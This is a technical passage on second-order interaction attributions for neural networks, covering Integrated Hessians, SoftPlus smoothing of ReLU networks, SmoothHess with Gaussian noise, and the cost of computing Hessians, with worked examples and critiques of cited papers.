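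(−z ln z) × pᵢpⱼ / (p₁ + … + p_d)

Integrated Hessians gives the same weight, −z ln z, to the mixed partial in a smooth model. For the hinge, z is 3/4 and both jumps are 1, which gives 0.216 × 1/2 = 0.108 again. The diagonal also keeps its first-order term. This rule needs only the gradients on the two sides of each kink, so it avoids both second derivatives and smoothing. But it requires locating every kink on the line, and a deep network can have a great many.

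### Lines that run along a kink

The denominator in the rule for kinks shrinks as the line becomes more nearly parallel to the kink, and the scores can then become very large. Consider max(x₁, x₂ + 0.05) at (1, 0.9) with a zero baseline. The output rises from 0.05 to 1. Halfway along the line x₁ overtakes x₂ + 0.05, and the slopes switch from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The jumps are p₁ = 1 and p₂ = −0.9, which nearly cancel in the denominator:

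Γ₁₂ = 0.347 × (1 × −0.9) / 0.1 ≈ −3.12

The main-effect entries are about 3.62 and 3.57. The table still sums to the correct 0.95 and its rows sum to the IG scores of 0.50 and 0.45, so checking completeness wouldn't reveal the problem. The discrete interaction is only −0.90. The large entries are the exact scores, so more computation wouldn't reduce them. They are large because a small change in either feature moves the crossing point far along the line, which changes how credit is divided between x₁ and x₂.

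In the extreme case, the line lies on the kink and IG itself is undefined, as in the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1). *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives a version of the theorem behind completeness that can apply to networks with ReLU or max pooling, but no such version can supply a gradient when none exists along the line.

IG does assign scores to inputs just off the diagonal, and it gives the whole output to the larger feature. Near (1, 1), a tiny change that makes x₁ the larger feature therefore moves its score from 0 to about 1. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) states more generally that, with ReLU or max functions, IG may fail to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is no fixed limit on how fast the scores can change with the input. A second round of IG differentiates these scores, which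 have no finite derivative at such a jump. The four corner outputs are still well defined, and they give a discrete interaction of −1.

### Replacing the activation

SoftPlus is a smooth stand-in for ReLU:

SoftPlus(u) = (1/b) × log(1 + exp(b u))

The sharpness b controls how closely SoftPlus follows ReLU. The slope of SoftPlus is the sigmoid of bu, which rises gradually from 0 to 1, while ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0. The second derivative of SoftPlus is a bump around u = 0 with height b/4 and width proportional to 1/b. The area under the bump is always 1, the size of the jump in ReLU's slope. As b grows, the bump becomes a narrow spike at ReLU's kink.

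Janizek and colleagues print the SoftPlus formula with exp(−b u), which is a sign error. The printed function approximates max(0, −u), so at u = 0.5 and sharpness b = 10 it gives 0.0007, while the correct formula gives 0.5007.

Janizek and colleagues explain a trained ReLU network by replacing every ReLU with SoftPlus, keeping the weights, and computing Integrated Hessians on the result. The network needs no retraining, and the original can still make the predictions. However, the explanation describes the SoftPlus copy, so it is useful only if the copy behaves like the original.

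SoftPlus exceeds ReLU by at most ln 2/b, about 0.69/b, with the largest gap at u = 0. With one hidden layer, the output can therefore change by at most 0.69/b times the sum of the absolute output weights. In deeper networks, later weights can amplify the errors of earlier layers, but for a fixed network the total error still shrinks in proportion to 1/b. Gradients don't have an equally general guarantee. Exactly at a kink, the slope of SoftPlus is 1/2 for every b, while ReLU's slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other.

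Janizek and colleagues write that earlier work had "proved" that replacing ReLU with SoftPlus minimally perturbs a model's outputs and first-order attributions. They cite *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019), but its evidence is mostly experimental. Dombrowski and colleagues looked for barely visible changes to an image that would turn its attribution map into that of another image. Their search needed the network's second derivatives, which are zero for a ReLU network, so they ran it on a SoftPlus copy and tested the altered images on the original network. They used the image classifier VGG-16 and 100 images for each of six attribution methods. The copy was close enough to the original for the attacks to transfer, as the altered images' attribution maps closely resembled their targets and no classification changed.

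Dombrowski and colleagues also compared the gradient maps of the ReLU and SoftPlus networks directly, and the maps matched well at high sharpness. The sharpness needed depends on the architecture. For most networks, they raised the sharpness b from 10 to 100 during the search, but for DenseNet-121 they used 30 to 300, because at smaller values the SoftPlus maps did not resemble the ReLU maps.

One of their two theorems bounds how much the normalised gradient of a SoftPlus network can differ between two inputs with the same output. The bound is proportional to b and to the distance between the inputs, measured along the surface of equal output. The other theorem shows that, for a single unit without a constant term, the SoftPlus gradient equals the average ReLU gradient over randomly perturbed inputs, with the amount of noise depending on b and on the size of the unit's weights. Neither theorem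 bounds the difference between the original network and its SoftPlus copy.

### The choice of sharpness

The hinge shows the trade-offs between different values of b. The last column gives the Hessian at the input, a simpler interaction score that does not integrate along a path.

| Activation in the hinge | Output change | Each main-effect entry | Each interaction entry | Mixed partial at (1, 1) |
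|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftPlus, b = 1 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.055 | 0.235 |
| SoftPlus, b = 10 | 0.501 | 0.145 | 0.105 | 0.066 |
| SoftPlus, b = 100 | 0.500 | 0.142 | 0.108 | practically 0 |
| ReLU, with IG applied to IG | 0.500 | 0.142 | 0.108 | 0 |

At sharpness 1, the smoothed function approximates the original network poorly. Its output changes by 0.77 instead of 0.5, and most of the excess goes to the main effects. The entries still sum to 0.77, so the completeness check passes, and the error is visible only when the smoothed function is compared with the original network. At sharpness 10, the output at the input is 0.501 and the interaction entry is within 3% of its limit.

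The Hessian at the input has no useful limit as the sharpness b increases. Between b = 1 and b = 10, it rises to about 0.45 near b = 3, then falls towards zero as the bump narrows and no longer reaches the input. A user could get almost any value between 0 and 0.45 by choosing b. Integrated Hessians converges because its path crosses the bump wherever it lies, and the bump's area stays the same as it grows taller and narrower. This is a strong reason to prefer the path integral for ReLU networks.

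Convergence requires that the line cross the kinks at an angle. One can write max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) and replace the ReLU. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the SoftPlus then stays at the centre of its bump, where the mixed partial is −b/4. The total weight on the mixed partial is 1/4, so

Γ₁₂ = −b/16 and Γ₁₁ = Γ₂₂ = 1/2 + b/16

At sharpness 10, the interaction entry is −0.625 and each main-effect entry is 1.125. At sharpness 100, they are −6.25 and 6.75. The output change is 1 and each IG score is 1/2 at every sharpness, so the usual checks again fail to reveal the problem. The replacement makes the formula computable for this function, but it cannot supply a value that doesn't exist for the original function. A user can detect the problem by repeating the calculation at a higher sharpness to see whether the individual entries converge.

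Sharpness also depends on how the network is written. The functions max(0, u) and (1/10) × max(0, 10u) are identical, but after the replacement at sharpness b, the first has sharpness b and the second has sharpness 10b. For the hinge with b = 1, one version gives an interaction entry of 0.055 and the other gives 0.105. With SoftPlus replacement, Integrated Hessians therefore satisfies implementation invariance only in the limit of high sharpness, and only where that limit exists.

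Within a single network, a given b also smooths units with large weights less than units with small weights, because units with large weights switch over a shorter distance in the input. Torop and colleagues criticise the replacement because smoothing every internal unit gives only coarse control over the result. Their method instead smooths the network's output with Gaussian noise.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) use the term "explanation gap" for the mismatch between the explanations of a smoothed copy and those of the original network. They trained image networks that differed only in the sharpness of their activations and measured the fine detail in their gradient maps. Networks with sharper activations had more detailed, noisier-looking maps on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. This detail comes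 from the function that the network has learned, so smoothing it away afterwards removes real information about that function. Training with a smooth activation from the start avoids replacing it later, so the explained network is the one that makes the predictions. Torop and colleagues mention an interaction method whose developers did this with GELU, another smooth activation, for regression tasks. The drawback is that this approach can't be used on a network that someone else has already trained.

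### How many points the integral needs

Higher sharpness makes the copy more faithful but the integral harder to compute. At b = 100, the width of the bump at half its height is less than 2% of the length of the hinge's line, so a coarse set of points can land on it or miss it. With the single-integral formula and 10 evenly spaced midpoints, one point falls exactly on the kink, and the estimate of the interaction entry is 0.539, five times too large. With 20 midpoints, the nearest points fall on either side of the bump, and the estimate is 0.014, far too small. At b = 10, 10 points give 0.106, close to the exact value of 0.105.

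These errors show up as a completeness gap. At b = 100, the whole table should sum to 0.5, but it sums to 2.2 with 10 points and 0.13 with 20. In a real network, the line may cross many bumps of different widths, so a user can't easily choose points to suit them all.

Janizek and colleagues give a bound for one layer. For the function SoftPlus(w·x) with d input features, they state that the number of interpolation points needed for an error of at most ε is

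k ≤ O(d × b² / ε)

The bound grows with b², so halving the sharpness b would cut it to a quarter. For IG alone, the corresponding bound grows with b. The proof compares the sums that use the left and right ends of each interval. If the integrand only rises or falls along the line, the exact integral lies between the two sums. The difference between them depends on how fast the second derivative changes, and for SoftPlus the third derivative is at most b²/(6√3). The path length and the size of the weights also matter, but they are held fixed in the bound.

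The proof has two weaknesses. First, it assumes a baseline of zero and a unit without a constant term, so the bump is centred on the baseline and the second derivative falls all along the line. The hinge has the constant −1.5, which puts the bump in the middle of the line, so the bound doesn't cover even this function. Second, the final error estimate contains a factor of (2k − 1)/k, which approaches 2 instead of shrinking as k grows. Dividing by k², the number of cells in a k by k grid, would make the factor shrink as intended, but k would then count the points for each of the two integrals, for a total of k². The bound is best read as a rough indication that sharper activations need more points.

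For deeper networks, Janizek and colleagues rely on experiments. They used two networks with random weights, one with 5 hidden layers and one with 10, each with 50 units per layer. They computed Integrated Hessians for 10 random inputs with 100 features, at sharpness 1, 5, 10 and 20 and with up to 200 points. The completeness error fell faster at lower sharpness in both networks, and the effect was stronger in the deeper one. Each network's weights stayed the same at every sharpness, so the difference between sharpness levels must come from the activation.

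This supports the claim that smoothing speeds up convergence, but the networks were untrained, and training may produce sharper transitions. The test also measures only how quickly each smoothed network's scores add up to its own output change, not how close they are to the scores that IG applied to IG would give for the ReLU network. On the hinge, a SoftPlus with sharpness 1 would do well in such a test even though it halves the interaction.

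### Architectures with smooth activations

Many current networks don't need the SoftPlus replacement. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern architectures. Among the image models it tests, ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU, while EVA-02 and EfficientNet use SiLU, which multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid. All four models have well-defined second derivatives.

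Mehrpanah and colleagues still call ReLU networks the most common variant in vision. ResNet and VGG use only ReLU activations, while MobileNetV4 combines ReLU stages with smooth attention blocks. In a mixed network like MobileNetV4, the Hessian can be non-zero and still omit the contributions of the ReLU kinks, so non-zero interaction scores do not prove that the formula applies.

Max pooling, which passes on the largest of several neighbouring values, also creates kinks, and replacing the ReLUs does not remove them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that a smooth maximum can replace the max function, just as SoftPlus replaces ReLU. The convolutional sentiment model that Janizek and colleagues compare with DistilBERT contains a max-pooling layer, so its interaction scores need this correction too.

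The integral can also be hard to approximate with a smooth activation such as GELU. If a unit's weights are large, GELU switches over a very short distance in the input and behaves much like a ReLU. The second derivatives then exist everywhere, but they are concentrated in narrow bumps, so approximating the integral takes as many points as it does with a SoftPlus of high sharpness.

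## SmoothHess: smoothing the output instead of the neurons

SmoothHess also explains a smooth version of a ReLU network, but it leaves the activations unchanged. It averages the network's output over random changes to the input and takes the Hessian of that average. Torop and colleagues designed it to describe how features interact near one input, so it needs no baseline or path.

### Averaging before differentiating

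Let δ be a noise vector with an independent Gaussian value for each feature, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed function is the average output over the noise:

h(x) = E[f(x + δ)]

The function h is the convolution of f with a Gaussian, so it has derivatives of every order, even where f has kinks. SmoothHess is the Hessian of h at x.

For a ReLU network, averaging the Hessian of f over many noisy copies of x gives zero, because the Hessian is zero at almost every copy. The Hessian of h can be nonzero because moving x changes the share of noisy copies on each side of a kink, which changes the average slope.

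First derivatives don't have this problem, because the average gradient over the noisy copies equals the gradient of h. This average is an attribution method called SmoothGrad, designed to make gradient maps less noisy.

### Stein's lemma

Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, relates the average slope of a function g under Gaussian noise to the average of noise times output:

E[∂g/∂xᵢ (x + δ)] = E[δᵢ × g(x + δ)] / σ²

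To get second derivatives, we would set g to the slope ∂f/∂xⱼ, but the lemma doesn't apply to a ReLU network because its slope jumps at the kinks. With this g, the left side is zero, while the right side generally isn't. Torop and colleagues prove that the right side equals the Hessian of h, so it is still useful.

A short derivation shows why. Write q for the density of the noise. The slope of h in feature j is the average slope of f:

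∂h/∂xⱼ (x) = ∫ ∂f/∂xⱼ (z) × q(z − x) dz

Here x appears only inside q, which is smooth. The second derivative therefore acts on q and never on the jumping slope. For a Gaussian, the derivative of q(z − x) with respect to xᵢ is (zᵢ − xᵢ)/σ² × q(z − x). Since z − x is the noise δ, this gives

∂²h/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x) = E[δᵢ × ∂f/∂xⱼ (x + δ)] / σ²

The noise has mean 0 and variance σ², so the right side is the coefficient from a linear regression of the slope in feature j on the noise in feature i. It is positive if the slope in j tends to be higher when i is higher, which matches the definition of an interaction.

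Moving both derivatives onto the Gaussian removes the need for gradients altogether. *A Gaussian smoothing-based zeroth-order method for Goldstein second-order stationarity* (2026) derives this version for optimisation problems. For two different features, it is

∂²h/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x) = E[δᵢδⱼ × f(x + δ)] / σ⁴

This form suits models that return only outputs, but it usually needs more samples than the gradient-based form. For the hinge at (1, 1) with σ = 0.1, an estimate from a single draw has a standard deviation of about 56, compared with about 7 with gradients.

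### The hinge

For the hinge max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), only the sum of the two noise values matters. This sum is Gaussian with standard deviation s = √2 × σ. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) gives the average of a ReLU whose input is Gaussian with mean u and standard deviation s:

u × Φ(u/s) + s × φ(u/s)

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. Differentiating twice with respect to u gives φ(u/s)/s, the density of the ReLU's noisy input at the kink. At (1, 1), u is 0.5.

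| Noise σ | Smoothed output at (1, 1) | Slope in each feature | Mixed partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.504 | 0.961 | 0.296 |
| 0.35 | 0.540 | 0.844 | 0.484 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.760 | 0.439 |
| 1 | 0.849 | 0.638 | 0.265 |

The straight-line distance from the input to the kink is 0.35. If the noise is much smaller than this, almost no copies cross the kink, and the interaction nearly vanishes. The score peaks when σ equals this distance, then declines as the noise spreads the kink's effect over a wider area. A user therefore has to report σ along with the score.

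The SoftPlus Hessian at this input behaves similarly, ranging from 0 to about 0.45 depending on the sharpness. The two methods differ little for a single ReLU unit, but they differ more in deep networks, where SoftPlus smooths every unit separately while Gaussian noise acts on the input.

Unlike the SoftPlus scores, the SmoothHess scores also don't depend on how the network is written.

### Estimating the table

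The expectation has no simple formula for a real network, so Torop and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Draw a noise vector δ.
2. Compute the gradient of the original network at x + δ.
3. Multiply every noise value by every entry of the gradient, which gives a d-by-d table, and divide by σ².
4. Average the tables over n draws.
5. Average the result with its transpose.

The last step is necessary because entry ij uses the noise in feature i and the slope in feature j, while entry ji uses the reverse. The two entries have the same expectation but differ in a finite sample. The pseudocode in the appendix adds the transpose without halving the sum, so a literal implementation would double every score.

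SmoothGrad takes almost no extra computation, since it is the average of the gradients from step 2. Together, SmoothGrad and SmoothHess give a quadratic approximation of the network around x.

Torop and colleagues also bound the number of draws needed to keep the error below a chosen limit with high probability. They measure the error as the largest that the estimated table makes in any direction of unit length. The number of draws grows in proportion to the number of features and to one over the square of the error limit, so halving the limit takes four times as many draws. Requiring a higher probability adds few draws. The bound contains constants that depend on the network and the noise, so a user can't calculate from it how many draws a particular network needs.

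Small noise makes the sampling harder, because step 3 divides by σ². For the hinge at σ = 0.1, 10,000 gradients give a standard error of about 0.07, 13 times the true value of 0.005. Torop and colleagues found that using each noise vector together with its negative can speed up convergence. The average contribution of such a pair is

δᵢ × [∂f/∂xⱼ (x + δ) − ∂f/∂xⱼ (x − δ)] / (2σ²)

This is a finite difference of slopes, as in Deep Feature Interaction Maps, but with random changes to all features at once. If no slope changes between the two points, the pair contributes zero instead of adding noise. With 5,000 pairs, the standard error for the hinge falls to about 0.004, which is still nearly as large as the score because only about 4 pairs in 10,000 have a point beyond the kink.

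### Choosing the noise scale

With many features, the length of the noise vector is almost always close to σ√d, because its square is the sum of d terms that each average σ². Torop and colleagues therefore set σ = r/√d to describe the network at a distance r from the input. They call r/√d the variance in one passage, but their experiments use it as the standard deviation.

The smoothing reaches much less far in any one direction than this radius suggests. For an image of 784 pixels and a radius of 1, σ is 1/28, or about 0.036, so the noise has a total length of about 1 but moves the input only about 0.036 in any one direction. A kink 0.5 away from the input is 14 standard deviations off and contributes practically nothing, although it cuts through the ball of radius 1. The score therefore describes the effect of small simultaneous changes to all pixels and is a poor guide to the effect of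 switching one pixel from black to white.

The noise can differ between features. With a general covariance matrix Σ, the estimator multiplies by the inverse of Σ instead of dividing by σ². A user can add noise to age and blood pressure on each feature's own scale, or keep a feature nearly fixed by giving it almost no noise. Torop and colleagues used equal, independent noise in all their experiments, so they haven't shown how well other choices work in practice.

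### Two functions with known interactions

The first experiment used the function K × x₁x₂, where the interaction K is 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants of the plane. Torop and colleagues trained a 6-layer ReLU network to reproduce this function and measured the interaction at the origin, where the quadrants meet. Noise that is equal in all directions gives each quadrant the same weight, so the smoothed interaction should be the average, 2.5.

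SmoothHess stayed close to 2.5 for noise variances from about 0.003 to 1. Below that range, it picked up small irregularities in the trained network. Torop and colleagues tried sharpness values from 0.1 to 10,000 for the SoftPlus Hessian, but it reached 2.5 only in a narrow range somewhere between 100 and about 3,000. The result shows that Gaussian smoothing treats the directions evenly. However, the average of 2.5 is not the interaction in any quadrant, and it hides the negative interaction in one of them.

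In a second function, the interaction was 1 within a radius of 1.2 around the origin and −5 beyond it. SmoothHess gave about 1 at low noise and moved towards −5 as the noise grew. The SoftPlus Hessian showed no such pattern as its sharpness changed. The label jumps at the boundaries between zones, so a ReLU network can't reproduce it exactly, and the network's interactions may differ from the intended ones.

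Comparing scores at several noise levels can thus reveal an interaction that changes with distance. However, both functions have only two features, so neither experiment tests whether SmoothHess can pick out the interacting pairs among many pairs that don't interact.

### How well the scores predict nearby outputs

On image classifiers, Torop and colleagues tested whether the scores describe the network's behaviour near an input. They combined SmoothHess and SmoothGrad into the quadratic approximation

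f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ Gᵢ Δᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Δᵢ Δⱼ

where G is SmoothGrad and H is SmoothHess. They drew random points within a given radius of the image and averaged the squared difference between this approximation and the network's true output. The tests covered MNIST (handwritten digits), FMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). For each dataset they explained the score of the predicted class and one unit in the last hidden layer, at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

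SmoothHess with SmoothGrad had the lowest average error in all 18 settings. The table shows the results for class scores at two of the radii.

| Approximation | MNIST, radius 1 | CIFAR10, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothHess and SmoothGrad | 0.000067 | 0.022 |
| SoftPlus Hessian and gradient | 0.000081 | 0.033 |
| SmoothGrad alone | 0.00039 | 0.086 |
| SoftPlus gradient alone | 0.00039 | 0.090 |
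| Plain gradient | 0.067 | 1.2 |

Adding second derivatives cut the error to about a quarter or less of SmoothGrad's in these two settings, so the interactions carry information about the network. The advantage over SoftPlus varied more, with error between 9% and 93% lower across the 18 settings.

The CIFAR10 averages are uncertain because they come from 100 images with very uneven errors. SmoothHess's error for the class score at radius 0.5 had a standard deviation of 0.11 across images, five times its average. A repeat with a larger network, ResNet101, gave clearer evidence. At the same radius, the average error was 0.00095 for SmoothHess and 0.0026 for SoftPlus, with standard deviations about as large as the averages.

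This test also favours SmoothHess by construction. When one fits a quadratic function to the outputs f(x + δ) by least squares under Gaussian noise, the product δᵢδⱼ is uncorrelated with all other terms, so its best coefficient is E[δᵢδⱼ × f(x + δ)]/σ⁴, which is the SmoothHess score. SmoothGrad likewise gives the best linear coefficients. The test draws points from a ball instead of a Gaussian and fixes the constant at f(x), but with many features the Gaussian noise can closely match the ball. A low error therefore mainly confirms that the sampling works. Faith-Shap similarly defines its scores as the best quadratic fit over on-off settings.

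The more useful finding is that the noise was easy to set. Torop and colleagues tried only three values of σ in each of 18 settings, and the middle one, 0.75r/√d, worked best every time. For SoftPlus, they tried over a hundred values of sharpness. The best value for class scores at radius 0.25 was 400 on MNIST but 11.5 on CIFAR10, so a user has to search again for each network.

They then used the quadratic approximations to find small changes to an image that would lower the predicted class's probability. SmoothHess with SmoothGrad gave the strongest attacks, or tied for the strongest, in 14 of 15 settings. It lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points more than SmoothGrad alone, so the interactions added little here. For the largest changes on CIFAR10, SmoothGrad alone was better, reducing accuracy to 0%, compared with 4.5% for the combination.

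The attacks also confirm that a class probability's ordinary Hessian is a poor substitute for smoothing. On CIFAR10 with changes of size 0.3, attacks using the plain gradient left accuracy at 41.0%, and adding the Hessian lowered it only to 40.5%. Attacks using SmoothHess with SmoothGrad lowered it to 26.5%.

### Coughs in a breathing test

In spirometry, a patient blows into a device that records the exhaled volume over time. Doctors assess lung health from the volume exhaled in the first second and normally discard recordings interrupted by coughing. Torop and colleagues trained a convolutional network to predict this volume from 8,721 such recordings in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Each recording had 300 time points, which they grouped into half-second intervals for display.

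They examined two recordings. In the first, the patient coughed within four seconds, which flattened the curve. The first half-second received a low SmoothGrad attribution and interacted most strongly with this flat stretch. In the second recording, which had no cough in the first four seconds, the first half-second had a high attribution and weaker interactions, which peaked near small fluctuations later in the curve. This difference is plausible, because a cough should change how the network uses the start of the curve, but two examples without known interactions can't establish it.

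Comparing two networks on the first recording is more informative, because their architectures suggest what to expect. One network had narrow convolution filters, which combine only nearby time points until the last layers. Its interactions were mostly between neighbouring times, while the network with wide filters had interactions across long stretches of the recording.

### Neighbourhood or path

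Integrated Hessians divides the change in output from the baseline to the input among features and pairs of features, while SmoothHess measures how quickly the output's slope in one feature near the input changes as another feature changes. The table compares the two methods at the all-ones input, with a zero baseline where one is needed.

| Function | SmoothHess, σ = 0.1 | SmoothHess, σ = 0.5 | Pair's total in Integrated Hessians | Discrete interaction of x₁ and x₂ |
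|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 1 | 2/9 | 0 with x₃ off, 1 with x₃ on |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) | 0.005 | 0.44 | 0.216 | 1/2 |

The noise doesn't affect the two products, because independent errors with mean 0 leave the average of a product unchanged. For x₁x₂x₃, SmoothHess gives each pair a score of 1 because the remaining variable is on at the input. The three scores sum to 3, although the output changes by only 1.

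SmoothHess does not satisfy completeness, and its quadratic approximation can be very inaccurate at the baseline. For the hinge with σ = 0.1, the approximation gives an output of −1.49 at (0, 0), where the true output is 0. A path method is therefore the better choice for explaining why a prediction differs from a reference case.

SmoothHess doesn't need a baseline, but it requires choosing a noise scale, which can also determine the result. For an input in a wide flat region, such as (1, 1) in the XOR network, low noise gives a score near zero, as the ordinary Hessian does, while the path of Integrated Hessians crosses the region's edge.

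SmoothHess is safer when the line from the baseline runs along a kink. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), Integrated Hessians is undefined with a zero baseline, while SmoothHess gives −0.28/σ, which is −0.56 at σ = 0.5 and −2.8 at σ = 0.1. The score's magnitude still grows without limit as the noise shrinks, but the score is finite at every nonzero noise level and describes the function over a stated neighbourhood.

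### Later work

Gaussian smoothing has become common in the theory of explanations. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* calls it "the standard remedy" for ReLU networks and uses it to extend proofs about smooth networks to ReLU networks.

Two recent methods for computing interactions still smooth the activations. Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, score a feature's interactions by averaging the absolute mixed partials over a dataset and summing over all other features. They replace ReLU with SoftPlus, which they call efficient, and mention SmoothHess only as an alternative for users who want to control the smoothing in particular directions. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for image classifiers, uses a different smooth replacement for ReLU because SoftPlus gave noisier explanations. Convenience may explain why both smooth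 the activations, since the Hessian of a SoftPlus copy of the network can be computed directly, while SmoothHess has to estimate one from many noisy gradients.

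## The cost of Hessians, and H-Sets as a way to use fewer of them

An interaction table has one entry for each ordered pair of features, so doubling the number of features quadruples its size. For d features and k points on the path, Janizek and colleagues state that Integrated Hessians needs on the order of k × d² passes through the network. They count each entry as a separate calculation, but software for computing derivatives can produce a whole row of the Hessian at once. This reduces the number of passes by a factor of d, though the table stays the same size.

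### One row at a time

A Hessian-vector product multiplies the Hessian by a vector v without forming the Hessian. It is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves in the direction v. One way to compute it is to add up the entries of the gradient with v as the weights, which gives a single number, and then take the gradient of that number:

Hv = ∇(∇f · v)

If v is 1 for feature i and 0 for all others, the Hessian-vector product is row i of the Hessian. For x₁x₂x₃, the gradient is (x₂x₃, x₁x₃, x₁x₂). The vector (1, 0, 0) selects x₂x₃, whose gradient is (0, x₃, x₂), the first row. At a fraction z of the way from the zero baseline to the all-ones input, this row is (0, z, z). Integrating it along the line with the weight −z ln z gives (0, 1/9, 1/9), and the last two numbers are the interactions of x₁ with x₂ and x₃. The diagonal entry also needs a first-order term, but the same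 calculation already produces the gradient for that term.

One row of Integrated Hessians therefore takes one product per path point, and the whole table takes k × d products.

Pearlmutter published this way of multiplying by the Hessian in 1994. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of layers, as *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (2026) confirms. Estimates of the compute needed for one product vary. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at about 12 times that of evaluating f, *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) at about three gradients or nine forward passes, and *Rod Flow* (2026) at roughly two gradients.

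The figure of nine forward passes is for derivatives with respect to the network's weights. Explaining a prediction needs only derivatives with respect to the input, which take less work. In a linear layer, the forward pass, the backward pass, and the rate of change of each in the direction v take one matrix multiplication apiece. A Hessian-vector product therefore takes about as much computation as four forward passes, or two input gradients.

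The table shows this estimate for a network with 500 features and a path of 50 points. It includes ArchDetect, Tsang and colleagues' detection method, which compares four outputs per pair in each of two settings. Many of these outputs are shared between pairs, so ArchDetect needs only d² + d + 2 distinct outputs for d features.

| Method | Work for all pairs, one input | With 500 features |
|---|---|---|
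| Integrated Hessians, entry by entry | k × d² passes | 12.5 million passes |
| Integrated Hessians, row by row | k × d products | 25,000 products, or about 100,000 forward passes |
| ArchDetect | d² + d + 2 forward passes | 250,502 forward passes |
| Hessian at the input only | d products | 500 products, or about 2,000 forward passes |

When the Hessian is computed one row at a time, Integrated Hessians takes less computation than ArchDetect once the number of features exceeds about four times the number of path points. Janizek and colleagues found 50 to 300 points sufficient, which puts the threshold between 200 and 1,200 features. They used 256 points for the language model DistilBERT and 200 for a heart disease model with 13 features, which they think was probably more than necessary.

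### Sentences and images

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. With 768 numbers per word, a 20-word sentence has 15,360 input features, and its full table of feature pairs has about 236 million entries. Readers want one score per pair of words, so Janizek and colleagues sum the scores over the embedding dimensions.

The product Hv can do half of this summing. For one word's scores, v equals the difference between input and baseline on that word's 768 numbers, and 0 elsewhere. Each entry of Hv is then a sum over that word's numbers. Multiplying each entry by the matching difference between input and baseline, then adding the results within each other word, gives that other word's score with the first.

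This takes 20 products per path point instead of 15,360. With 256 points, the total falls from about 3.9 million products to 5,120. It gives the same result as summing the full table, because the Hessian times a sum of vectors equals the sum of the separate products. The shortcut would not work for a sum of absolute values, which requires computing each entry separately.

An image has no such natural grouping. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features across its three colour channels. The full table has about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ entries and takes about 90 GB at four bytes each. Computing it with 50 path points requires about 7.5 million products, which would take around two hours for one image at a thousand products per second. The table would also be too large for anyone to read.

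Grouping the pixels into 50 regions would reduce this to 50 products per path point, but the user would have to choose the regions in advance. Knowing which entries of the Hessian are zero would also help, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* notes, but an image classifier's Hessian rarely has such a pattern of zeros because the last layers combine information from the whole image. SmoothHess has the same problem, because the number of gradients it needs also grows with the number of features, and its table is just as large.

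### The 2021 timing test

Janizek and colleagues timed several interaction methods on a 5-layer network with 128 SoftPlus units per layer. They computed all pairwise interactions for 1,000 inputs, using versions of the network with 5, 50 and 500 input features. Exact Shapley-based scores would have taken far too long, so they estimated the Shapley interaction index from 200 random samples. Even this estimate did not finish for 500 features, and they estimated that it would take 1,000 hours in total. If each pair has its own 200 samples and each sample requires four model outputs, one input needs about 100 million forward passes.

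Integrated Hessians was also faster than several of the simpler methods when there were many features, even though Janizek and colleagues count on the order of d² passes for ArchDetect and k times as many for Integrated Hessians. They attribute the speed to deep learning libraries, which can propagate the whole Hessian through a network in parallel on a graphics processor. They consider the separate forward passes of the other methods hard to parallelise.

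The second part of this explanation is doubtful. Forward passes on different inputs don't depend on each other, so a user can stack thousands of them into one batch. Much of the measured lead over the simpler methods may therefore come from how each one was programmed. Parallel hardware also reduces the running time but not the amount of computation. A network with 128 units per layer is small enough for a graphics processor to handle many inputs at once, but a large image classifier may use the processor's full capacity with only a few, and the running time then grows with the number of inputs.

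Integrated Hessians' advantage over exact Shapley-based scores doesn't depend on hardware, because the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of features, d. By the row-by-row count, the computation for Integrated Hessians also grows more slowly than ArchDetect's, in proportion to d instead of d² for a fixed number of path points, although Janizek and colleagues don't claim this.

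### Cheaper second derivatives

Recent work on automatic differentiation has mostly reduced the constant factor. Software can compute derivatives forwards, from input to output, or backwards, as in network training. A Hessian-vector product needs two rounds of differentiation. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) finds that applying a forward round to a backward one often needs the least memory, because this order doesn't store the intermediate values of the inner backward pass.

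The saving depends on the implementation. *Sound Matching an Analogue Levelling Amplifier Using the Newton-Raphson Method* (2025) timed full Hessians in PyTorch. The default method, with two backward rounds, took 26.5 milliseconds and used 1,066 MB of memory. Forward-over-backward took 28.1 milliseconds and used 3,534 MB, which the paper attributes to poor memory use in its own code. Two forward rounds are a poor choice for a full Hessian, since each pass gives only one entry in the version that *IP-Basis PINNs* (2025) describes.

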